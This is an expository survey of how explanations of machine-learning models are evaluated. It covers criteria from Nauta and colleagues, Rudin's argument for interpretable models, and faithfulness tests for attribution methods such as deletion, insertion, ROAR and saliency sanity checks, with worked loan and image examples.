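*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) groups criteria from the literature into twelve properties. Six concern the content of an explanation, three its presentation and three its user.

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
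| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | How well it separates the prediction from alternatives |
| Covariate complexity | How complex its features and their interactions are |
| Compactness | How short it is |
| Composition | How clear its format and organisation are |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty |
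| Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| Coherence | How well it fits what people already know and believe |
| Controllability | Whether the user can correct it or interact with it |

Correctness here means faithfulness, and coherence means plausibility. Contrastivity, compactness and context cover much of what Miller found that people want.

Nauta and colleagues divide completeness into how much of the model's internal working an explanation describes and how well the explanation accounts for the model's output. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, completeness only requires the scores to add up to the right total. A three-bar SHAP chart can meet that requirement and still describe almost nothing of the model's internal working.

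Nauta and colleagues recommend measuring as many properties as possible and treating the results as separate dimensions, so a user still has to decide how much each one matters. Few researchers had done this. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, 33% offered only selected examples as evidence and 58% included a quantitative evaluation. Most of those quantitative evaluations measured just one or two properties. Researchers most often measured coherence and the match with the model's output, ahead of correctness, so they tested plausibility more often than faithfulness.

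*EXCODER* (2026), which explains time-series classifiers, adopts several properties from the list. It assesses coherence by checking whether different explanation methods agree, a test Nauta and colleagues also include. This test is weak because methods can agree with each other and still conflict with what a user knows about the subject.

### Three levels of evaluation

A criterion also needs a way of checking whether an explanation meets it. Nauta and colleagues describe a scheme that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, with three levels:

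- **Application-grounded:** experts use the explanations in their real work. For example, loan officers could review actual applications with and without SHAP charts.
- **Human-grounded:** lay people do a simplified task. They might see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output, which measures simulatability.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers compute a substitute measure, such as the length of the explanation or the change in the output when they remove important features.

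Tests with experts come closest to real use, but they are expensive, and suitable experts may be hard to find. Substitute measures are quick enough to compare thousands of variants of a method. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once studies with people have shown that the type of explanation is understandable. Without such studies, researchers may improve a score that has little to do with whether people understand the explanation.

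Another reason some researchers give for evaluating explanations without people is that user studies favour simple explanations that match what participants expect, and so penalise methods that reflect the network more accurately. This is a fair objection to using such studies to test faithfulness, but a computed measure cannot show whether an explanation helps a loan officer make better decisions.

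Among the 312 papers, 22% included a user study, and 23% of those studies involved domain experts. This comes to about 16 papers.

### How the criteria conflict

Suppose the bank replaces its three-feature credit model with one that has forty features. The average score is still 0.70 and the applicant's is still 0.42. These are her SHAP scores, invented for this example.

| Features | Score |
|---|---|
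| Payment history | −0.09 |
| Debt | −0.06 |
| Age of her oldest account | −0.03 |
| Ten features of her neighbourhood | −0.01 each |
| The other 27 features, including income | 0 in total |

The full chart accounts for the whole difference of −0.28, but few applicants could understand forty bars. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the classic estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

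A chart of the top three features would be easy to read, and every number in it would be correct. But it would account for only −0.18 and would leave out her neighbourhood, which lowered her score by 0.10 in total, more than her payment history did. The bank could combine the ten neighbourhood features into one bar, which would be the longest. The chart would then be short and more complete, but the bank may not want to draw attention to how much an applicant's address matters.

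The most convincing explanation might be that her income was too low, because people expect banks to care about income. But this would be false if income was among the 27 small features and slightly raised her score. She could check her income but not its effect on the model, so she would have no obvious way to find out.

How serious the conflict is depends on her question. If she wants to know why the bank gave a loan to her brother, who lives in the same house, the neighbourhood is irrelevant, and a short chart that omits it leaves out nothing important. If she suspects that the bank discriminates against people from her area, the same chart omits the information she needs.

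*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) tries to combine the criteria in one definition. It defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a representative of a target group to understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. Because the information must be correct, the false statement about income would fail however many applicants it satisfied. But the definition does not specify how many of the forty features the bank should show, or whether the information must be correct about the model or about the applicant's ability to repay.

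### Defining correctness first

Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers should define what a correct explanation is before they design a method to produce one. They say researchers often let the method define the problem it is supposed to solve. LIME's inventors, for example, never specified which features it should highlight, so there is nothing to compare its output with. Properties such as giving unused features a score of zero are useful checks, but an explanation can pass them and still not answer the user's question.

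One proposal is for researchers to find out what users need to know, turn this into a formal problem, design a method for it, and test the method with proofs and with artificial data for which the right answer is known. Only then would they improve other qualities, such as robustness.

Correctness would then have several definitions. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a doctor wants to be sure that a clinical model does not rely on misleading correlations, and a developer wants a list of all the features a model uses so that she can delete the rest. The developer's list would not help the regulator much, because it would include sex whether the hiring model used it to predict an applicant's performance or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature.

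A formal definition can also show that the available data are not enough to answer a question. Haufe and colleagues cite a proof that reliable advice on recourse generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relations between the features, which observational data cannot provide.

No proof can show that a formal definition captures what people meant. The regulator's word "unduly", for instance, involves a legal and moral judgement, and a method could satisfy a precise definition that misses the word's intended meaning. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend seeking consensus among people from different disciplines and professions. Their approach would still be an improvement, because critics can examine a written definition more easily than an algorithm with no stated aim.

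### Starting from the question

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as the mean and the median. A mean reduces a large dataset to one number, and an attribution reduces a complicated function to a short list of numbers. Statisticians use the mean and the median for different questions, rather than asking which is better in general, and they know the limitations of each, such as the mean's sensitivity to extreme values. Bordt and colleagues want researchers to state just as clearly which questions an explanation can answer.

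Bordt and colleagues find most attribution methods lacking by this standard. The methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. The researchers contrast this with computable functions, which mathematicians in the 1930s defined in several ways that turned out to be equivalent.

They also accept justifying a formal definition by listing the properties it must have and proving that only one candidate has them. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for Shapley values has this form, but a Shapley value has no clear meaning until someone chooses how to fill in hidden features.

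Bordt and colleagues advise using a more direct measure when one exists. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats two groups equally should compute a fairness measure rather than infer the answer from attributions. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues similarly in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is a means to ends such as justification and non-discrimination, and that there are often other ways to reach them.

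One objection is that an explanation can be useful for a purpose without being true. A heat map that highlighted punctuation whenever the classifier was wrong would be very useful for improving decisions, even if the classifier had not relied on the punctuation. Bordt and colleagues could answer that such a map has no clear relation to which words the classifier relied on, and that users must not read it as showing this.

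Another objection is that people affected by decisions also need explanations. Bordt and colleagues expect most explanations to be useful mainly to experts, since even scientists often misinterpret much simpler statistics such as *p*-values. They make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the model to give another result, because these require no special training. Supporters of human-centred explanation believe people should be able to understand an AI system's decision in much the same way as a person's, but Bordt and colleagues consider the similarity superficial.

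Bordt and colleagues take a position close to that of Haufe and colleagues, since both groups would start with a specific question. They differ more on benchmarks. Bordt and colleagues point out that it would be absurd to compare the mean and the median on a collection of data sets to see which has the better interpretation. This is true until researchers specify the question. After that, artificial data with a known answer can show that a method gets it wrong.

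### Replacing the black box

Rudin thinks that for important decisions, developers should stop explaining complicated models and build models that people can understand directly. If an explanation matched a model's calculations perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in places. If it agrees with the model only 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't fully trust it for any particular decision.

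Rudin adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the results of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. But age and criminal record are both correlated with race, and Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through them. Heat maps have a different fault: they leave out too much. In one example, the map showing why a picture might be a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map showing why it might be a flute. Clark and colleagues likewise found that heat maps highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it.

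Many developers accept these problems because they believe that simpler models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful quantities. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped more, because it let the researchers find and correct problems in the data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but according to Rudin a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. Complexity also leads to mistakes, because if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of COMPAS forms will have at least one.

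This argument is strong for a credit model with a few named features but weaker for photographs. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage there and that interpretability is much harder to define, although developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

Critics reply that a model is not understandable just because it belongs to a simple type. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many features may be harder to follow than a small neural network. A linear model's weights can also mislead, since the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test claims of inherent interpretability like any other claim, because many had regarded attention weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.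 Haufe and colleagues add that even the best possible linear model can give weight to features that carry no information about the answer by themselves.

These objections do not refute Rudin's main point. If the bank uses a short list of rules and shows it to the applicant, those rules determined her score, so there is no gap between the explanation and the model. She may still misunderstand what the rules imply about her finances. Rudin also says that no single definition of interpretability can fit all fields, so replacing black boxes would not produce one standard either.

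Günther and colleagues proved in November 2026 that the usefulness of post-hoc explanations for tabular data depends on how simple the model is. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already shows. A SHAP explanation is not informative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited size, because trees that behave very differently can produce the same prediction and the same scores. If the user knows that the tree has only a few levels, the explanation can rule out some of those behaviours. This supports Rudin's doubts about explaining complex models, but it also suggests a less drastic remedy, which is to limit a model's complexity and tell users the limit along with the explanation.

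## How is faithfulness to the model tested, and can the tests be trusted?

Nobody can check an attribution for a large network against the true importance of each feature, because that importance is unknown. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what mattered to the model, we would not need to estimate it.

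Researchers can train a network to depend on a planted feature, such as a watermark, and check whether the attribution identifies it, but the result may not carry over to other networks. For ordinary networks, they test indirectly by checking for effects they would expect if the attribution were faithful. For example, if a heat map highlights the important pixels, removing them should lower the classifier's score. If the map reflects what the network has learned, it should change when the network changes.

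### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, software replaces the feature ranked most important with a neutral value, such as grey, and runs the classifier again. It then replaces the second-ranked feature as well, and so on, recording the classifier's score each time. If the attribution is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

Suppose a photograph has three regions: a dog's head, its body and the lawn. Map A ranks them in that order, and Map B ranks them in reverse. The scores for "dog" are invented.

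| Regions removed | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The usual summary is the area under the curve of these scores, with the horizontal axis running from 0 (nothing removed) to 1 (everything removed). For Map A, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.7, 0.35 and 0.15, and each step is one third wide, so the area is 1.2 / 3 = 0.40. For Map B it is 1.9 / 3 = 0.63. A smaller area is better, so Map A does better on this test.

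Insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, starts from a blank image and adds the features back, most important first. A larger area is better here. Map A again does better, with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 and an area of 0.63, while Map B has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and an area of 0.40.

This test has many variants. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, also remove the least important pixels first, which should leave the classifier's score high. Another of their tests counts how many features they have to remove before the classifier changes its answer. Kibria and Lafond masked their bird photographs one patch at a time, both from most to least important and from least to most.

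Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features, so they can't show whether the numbers are right. Infidelity does use the numbers. It treats an attribution φ as a prediction of how much the score will change when the input changes by *I*, and averages the squared error:

E[(φ·*I* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²]

A simplified version works for the earlier two-feature credit model, which gave the applicant a score of 0.20. Hiding her income raised the score to 0.40, hiding her debt raised it to 0.60, and hiding both raised it to 0.50. The table compares these changes with her SHAP scores and with the LIME coefficients for a narrow kernel (σ = 0.5).

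| Hidden | Actual contribution to the score | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Debt | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Both | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.58 |

If the test hides one feature at a time, LIME's average squared error is 0.0001 and SHAP's is 0.0225, so LIME is far more accurate. If the test also hides both features together, LIME's error rises to 0.026 and SHAP's falls to 0.015, so SHAP is more accurate, even though neither explanation has changed. Which method scores better can therefore depend on which changes to the input the test's designer chooses to include.

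For tabular data, researchers often use a correlation instead. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) alters features and checks whether those with high importance scores change the prediction most. The resulting correlation, called a faithfulness estimate, runs from −1 to 1.

### Pictures the network has never seen

The main objection to these tests is that they run the classifier on inputs unlike anything in its training data. The same objection applies to occlusion and to SHAP's independent fill-in. Greying out parts of a dog photo, for example, may lower the "dog" score because the network was not trained on images with grey holes, even if the missing pixels did not matter.

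Hooker and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was still there, so the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

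The replacement value also affects which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods, using over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. It replaced the removed pixels with noise, a single colour, the average of the surrounding pixels and several other values. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement.

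They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. Take the score 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, for a picture with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by 0.6 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so a method should rank the second pixel higher, as gradient-times-input does. If the test instead shifts each pixel by 0.5, the changes are 1.5 and 0.5, so a method should rank the first pixel higher, as a plain gradient does. Picard and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients, RISE, occlusion and gradient-times-input are the best possible methods when the test fills pixels with zero, and that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are the best when it fills them with random noise.

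Insertion rankings looked much more stable than deletion rankings across 11 fillings, but this stability was misleading because insertion favored methods whose first few pixels quickly made the picture look normal, whatever the filling was. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filling, and 80% of its score came from steps at which the picture was still far from normal. In deletion, 80% of the score came from early steps, when the picture was still fairly normal.

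A good filling would remove information without making the picture strange. None of the usual fillings did both, and those that removed the most information produced the strangest pictures. Using a second model to paint in a plausible background did not solve the problem either. With most fillings, the network still predicted a class confidently when the filling replaced the whole picture. Picard and colleagues propose generating an image that leaves the network's last layer of features at zero and using it as the filling. This gave a better compromise than the existing fillings, but a developer has to generate a new image for every network.

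### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem of strange images with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the most important pixels in each picture, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
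4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

The new network was trained on images with grey areas, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels were informative. The faster accuracy falls as the software removes more pixels, the better the attribution method.

One check used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 useless features first. Without retraining the classifier, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until the informative features began to be removed.

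They then tested 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods did much better. Like SmoothGrad, they compute attributions for many noisy copies of a picture, but one averages the squares of the results and the other takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single attribution.

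ROAR's weakness is that it tests a different network from the one the attributions explain. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by their ears, and a map correctly highlights the ears. A new network trained on images without the ears can learn to use muzzles instead, so its accuracy hardly falls and the map scores badly despite being correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide an effect like this, and recommend removing different amounts to see where accuracy drops. Gevaert and colleagues add that the new network can learn from the shape of the grey area, since a dog-shaped hole reveals that the image showed a dog. They conclude that ROAR measures how informative pixels are in the data, not how much a given model uses them, and they left it out of their own comparison.

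Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that heat maps can get better ROAR results without containing any more information about the network. They blurred finished heat maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, and it may destroy some. Yet the blurred maps got better ROAR results in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also got better results in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant meant to correct some of ROAR's faults. These counts show only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small.

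Song and colleagues think smooth maps have an advantage over speckled ones in this test because of the shape of the removed area. When they removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy. When they removed half as a single random rectangle, accuracy was 28%. Neither removal used any information about a network. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a network can estimate a missing pixel from the ones around it, but not a missing block. Removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out something closer to blocks.

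### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that damage the network instead of altering the picture.

The first test replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The network gradually loses everything it has learned, so a heat map that depends on what it learned should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same, even when all the parameters were random.

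The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a network on them. The network can memorise the shuffled labels (Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95% accuracy on the training set), but it does no better than guessing on new pictures. Its heat maps should therefore differ from those of a properly trained network. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

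Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed to an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using a network. Its output looks much like a Guided Backpropagation map, and the outlines often fall on the object a person would consider important. A developer who judged by eye could therefore accept such a map as an explanation of a network that had learned nothing.

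For Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. After several blocks of layers were randomised, the outline of a bird remained visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs became random, so the correlation between the signed maps dropped to about zero almost immediately. Gradient-times-input multiplies gradients by the pixel values, and Integrated Gradients multiplies them by the pixels' difference from a baseline, which copies the picture's structure into the map. Many tools display only absolute values, which would hide the change in signs.

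Later researchers criticised these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the training task. If every picture contains a single object on a plain background, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The proposed alternative uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A faithful map should highlight a different object for each network. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version.

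Gevaert and colleagues describe two more criticisms of the test. Binder and colleagues showed that when only some layers are randomized, channels with strong activations still tend to contribute strongly to the output, so a faithful map may stay similar. Hedström and colleagues pointed out that the test scores a method best when its maps before and after randomization are completely uncorrelated, which favors methods whose maps are mostly noise.

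Gevaert and colleagues took account of this by randomising the whole network and repeating the test on eight image datasets. They counted a method as failing if the rank correlation between its maps from before and after randomisation was above 0.2. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on all eight datasets, while plain gradients and Integrated Gradients passed. XRAI and Score-CAM failed on many of the datasets, although their inventors had reported that they passed. XRAI's inventors had tested it only on handwritten digits, where Gevaert and colleagues also found that it passed, and Score-CAM's inventors had judged the maps only by eye.

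The two results for Guided Backpropagation are compatible, because its maps can depend on the network enough to separate a digit from a shape and still consist mostly of outlines from the picture. Such a map might help a developer who wants to know which of two objects a network used, but probably not one who wants to know which part of a dog's face it used. Passing the test shows even less than failing it, since a program that drew a new random map every time would also pass.

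### Robustness and complexity

Robustness measures check whether an explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity, for example, adds small random changes to a picture, recomputes the map each time and reports the largest difference from the original map:

max ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*y*)‖, over pictures *y* within a distance *r* of *x*

Here *E* is the attribution method. Gevaert and colleagues used 50 altered copies of each picture. A lower value is better because it means the explanation changes less when the input changes slightly. A loan applicant, for example, would have little reason to trust an explanation that changed completely when her income rose by a dollar.

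But a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would get a perfect robustness score, even though its explanations would be useless. A faithful method may score poorly if the network itself reacts sharply to small changes, as Smilkov and colleagues found when they tracked the derivatives of an image network. Some newer measures therefore compare the change in the map with the change in the network's output or internal activity.

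Complexity measures give better scores to explanations that concentrate importance on few features. This makes sense for a loan chart with forty bars, but less for a photograph. The three complexity measures examined in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) treat every pixel separately and ignore where it is, so a hundred highlighted pixels scattered over the picture count the same as a hundred that form a dog's ear. Of 17 methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the simplest image maps by these measures, while Grad-CAM and the attention methods gave some of the more complex ones. Klein and colleagues found this counter-intuitive because the Grad-CAM maps looked less noisy and more focused to them.

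The measures also conflict with each other. Blurring spreads importance over more pixels, so it usually worsens a map's complexity score but improves its ROAR result.

### Localisation

Localisation tests compare a heat map with the place where the evidence ought to be. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) join four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. If the class is "tabby cat" and the other two photographs show sports cars, positive importance should fall on the cats. One measure, precision, is the share of positive importance that falls there. A map with 60 units on the cats and 20 on the cars has a precision of 60 / 80 = 0.75, while a uniform map would score 0.50. Fresz and colleagues also use negative importance, which should fall on the cars.

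This test needs no hand-drawn outlines, but it assumes that the network finds evidence for a class only in pictures of that class. If a network uses sofas as evidence for cats, and one of the other pictures shows a dog on a sofa, a faithful map will highlight the sofa and score lower.

Another test uses an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to make a network give a wrong answer. If adding the patch changes the answer, the map should highlight the patch as the cause. Gevaert and colleagues caution that the network may have reacted to only part of the patch. Such patches also tend to have strong contrasts, so a method that just finds high-contrast areas could do well on the test.

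In medicine, specialists can mark where the evidence should be. One benchmark compares seven attribution methods with radiologists on images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, and their outlines were treated as correct. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely people agree. Grad-CAM generally matched the correct areas best of the seven methods, but its overlap with them was on average 24% lower than the second group's. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM did worse on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which may be partly because its grid is too coarse to trace them.

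As in the earlier comparison of Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on chest X-rays, the mismatch does not prove that the heat maps were wrong. Many patients with a collapsed lung have a tube in their chest to treat it, and a network could learn to look for the tube. A faithful heat map would then highlight the tube and miss the lung, which would help a developer find the network's error. A mismatch can also arise because the network used the right area and the map is wrong, or because both are at fault, and the overlap alone cannot distinguish these cases. The network was very good at detecting medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device in only about 36% of cases. Even this result doesn't establish whether the network or the map was at fault.

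Researchers can use the same kind of measurement to judge the network instead of the map. Kibria and Lafond compared two networks, one of which had first learned to write captions for bird photographs. The captioning network's maps gave less importance to the background and more to parts such as the beak and wings, so they concluded that it relied more on the bird. Two attribution methods showed the same pattern, which makes the conclusion more credible. However, it still depends on the maps being faithful.

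### Measures that disagree

If these tests all measured the same property, even imperfectly, they should rank attribution methods similarly. Klein and colleagues tested this by applying 20 measures to 17 attribution methods across images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. The table shows how some of the methods ranked on images under five measures of faithfulness, where 1 is the best and 17 the worst. Region perturbation is a form of deletion that alters whole areas.

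| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Region perturbation | ROAD | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 15 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Raw attention | 7 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 16 | 10 | 16 |

A researcher could make Integrated Gradients look good by reporting its insertion result, or bad by reporting its deletion result. Occlusion ranked near the top on one form of deletion and near the bottom on another. For some methods, including occlusion, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. They agreed much more about others, such as Expected Gradients and Kernel SHAP.

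Robustness measures conflict as well. Integrated Gradients came first on max-sensitivity but 13th on a measure of continuity.

Other studies have found similar disagreement. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed with more measures and eight image collections that most correlations between measures are low. Correlations were fairly high between versions of the same measure with different fillings, such as 0.87 between deletion with a constant colour and deletion with blurring. This need not contradict Picard and colleagues, because the correlations compare one method's results on different pictures. Two versions can give similar rankings of how difficult the pictures are for a method and still rank the methods differently.

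Gevaert and colleagues found that most faithfulness measures ranked explanation methods fairly inconsistently from one image to the next, so a comparison needs many images and a statistical test. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested methods on brain scans and chest X-rays, using a measure that starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels a method ranks as important. In some cases random pixels scored better than those chosen by established methods, so either those methods or the measure had failed badly.

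Researchers disagree about how far a result carries over to new data. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually held across similar data sets and networks, but changed greatly when they moved from images to other kinds of data. Gevaert and colleagues found large differences, but their collections ranged from tiny grey images of digits to full-size colour photographs, which may explain much of the difference.

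### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from faults described above, such as strange images and a bias towards blurred maps. But faithfulness measures would sometimes disagree even if they worked perfectly. Suppose a network can recognise a dog from either ear, and the muzzle provides some further evidence. In this invented example, its score for "dog" is 0.9 for the whole picture or for the muzzle with one ear, 0.7 for one or both ears without the muzzle, 0.5 for the muzzle alone and 0.1 for a blank picture. One map ranks the left ear first, the muzzle second and the right ear third. Another ranks the muzzle first, the left ear second and the right ear third.

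| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Left ear, muzzle, right ear | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Muzzle, left ear, right ear | **0.63** | 0.63 |

Deletion favours the map that starts with the muzzle, because removing the muzzle lowers the network's score most, while removing one ear makes no difference if the other is still there. Insertion favours the map that starts with an ear, because an ear is the strongest evidence by itself. Both results are correct, because the two tests measure different kinds of importance.

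Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between three common measures, which are infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The last two test a selected set of features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the software removes the set, and sufficiency is the fall when it keeps only the set. Shanklin and colleagues argue that everyone involved agrees on the general idea that a faithful explanation makes a correct claim about the model. But with a heat map or a list of scores, the claim is left unstated. It could be that the prediction depended on the highlighted features, that those features were enough to produce it, or that the numbers predict how the score will change.

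They sort eight measures by the claim each one tests.

| Claim | Measures |
|---|---|
| The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Changing the important features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, deletion and a similar test that alters features slightly |
| The important features are enough, or the others make no difference | Sufficiency, insertion and a test that alters only the unimportant features |

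On this view, a user should first decide what she wants the explanation to claim and then choose a measure that tests it, rather than look for one correct measure. Some disagreement will remain, because two deletion tests with different fillings may test the same claim and still rank the methods differently. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of filling is part of the claim or merely a source of error. In some cases the filling clearly changes the question, as the choice of baseline did for the loan applicant's income.

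Klein and colleagues recommend applying many measures, averaging each method's ranks and reporting how widely those ranks vary. By this standard, Expected Gradients was among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, and none of the 18 earlier comparisons they reviewed had included it. Averaging protects against choosing a single convenient measure, and a method like LIME that does badly on almost every measure of faithfulness for images is probably a poor choice for images. But the average depends on which measures are included. Most of their faithfulness measures remove or restore parts of the input, so averaging will not correct a weakness they share. An average can also hide a difference that matters to the user, as in the example of the ears.

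Without an agreed measure, a company can also more easily choose or adjust its explanations so that a model looks harmless. It has less room to do this if it names its measure, and how it will fill in missing features, before comparing methods. The measure should also match how people will use the explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debt, she will probably assume that the decision depended on the debt. An insertion test would not check that claim, because her debt could be enough by itself to produce a refusal even if the bank would have refused her without it.

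## What may one conclude from a high or low importance score?

A loan applicant who sees a long bar for debt may infer that debt helps predict who repays, that owing less would have raised her score, and that the model treats other applicants with large debts similarly. Each of these inferences can be wrong, even when the software has computed the attribution correctly.

### Does an important feature carry information about the answer?

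A feature can get a high score without being related to what the classifier predicts, though many users assume otherwise. It may be a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the answer by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues say that a method has the statistical association property if every feature that gets a significant score is statistically associated with the correct answer. A method that gives significant scores to suppressors lacks this property.

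In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading may be normal for a patient of 70 and high for a patient of 30. A good model therefore uses age to correct the reading.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. Applied to the disease, let *y* be 1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let *s* be the effect of age on blood pressure, with an average of zero. The model receives

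*x*<sub>1</sub> = *y* + *s* (the reading) and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *s* (the age effect)

The model *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is right every time. A model that used only *x*<sub>2</sub> could do no better than chance, because age is unrelated to the disease.

A young patient who is ill has *y* = 1 and an age effect of *s* = −1. Her reading is 0, which is average. Suppose that half of all patients are ill and that age effects of −1 and 1 are equally common.

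| Method | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP with independent fill-in, or Integrated Gradients from the average patient | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP with conditional fill-in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Independent SHAP gives all the credit to age and none to blood pressure. Conditional SHAP splits the credit, because neither feature is enough alone. A blood pressure reading of 0 could come from a young patient who is ill or an old one who is healthy. The Pattern method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, measures how each feature varies with the model's output across all patients. It gives age a score of zero because age and the output are unrelated.

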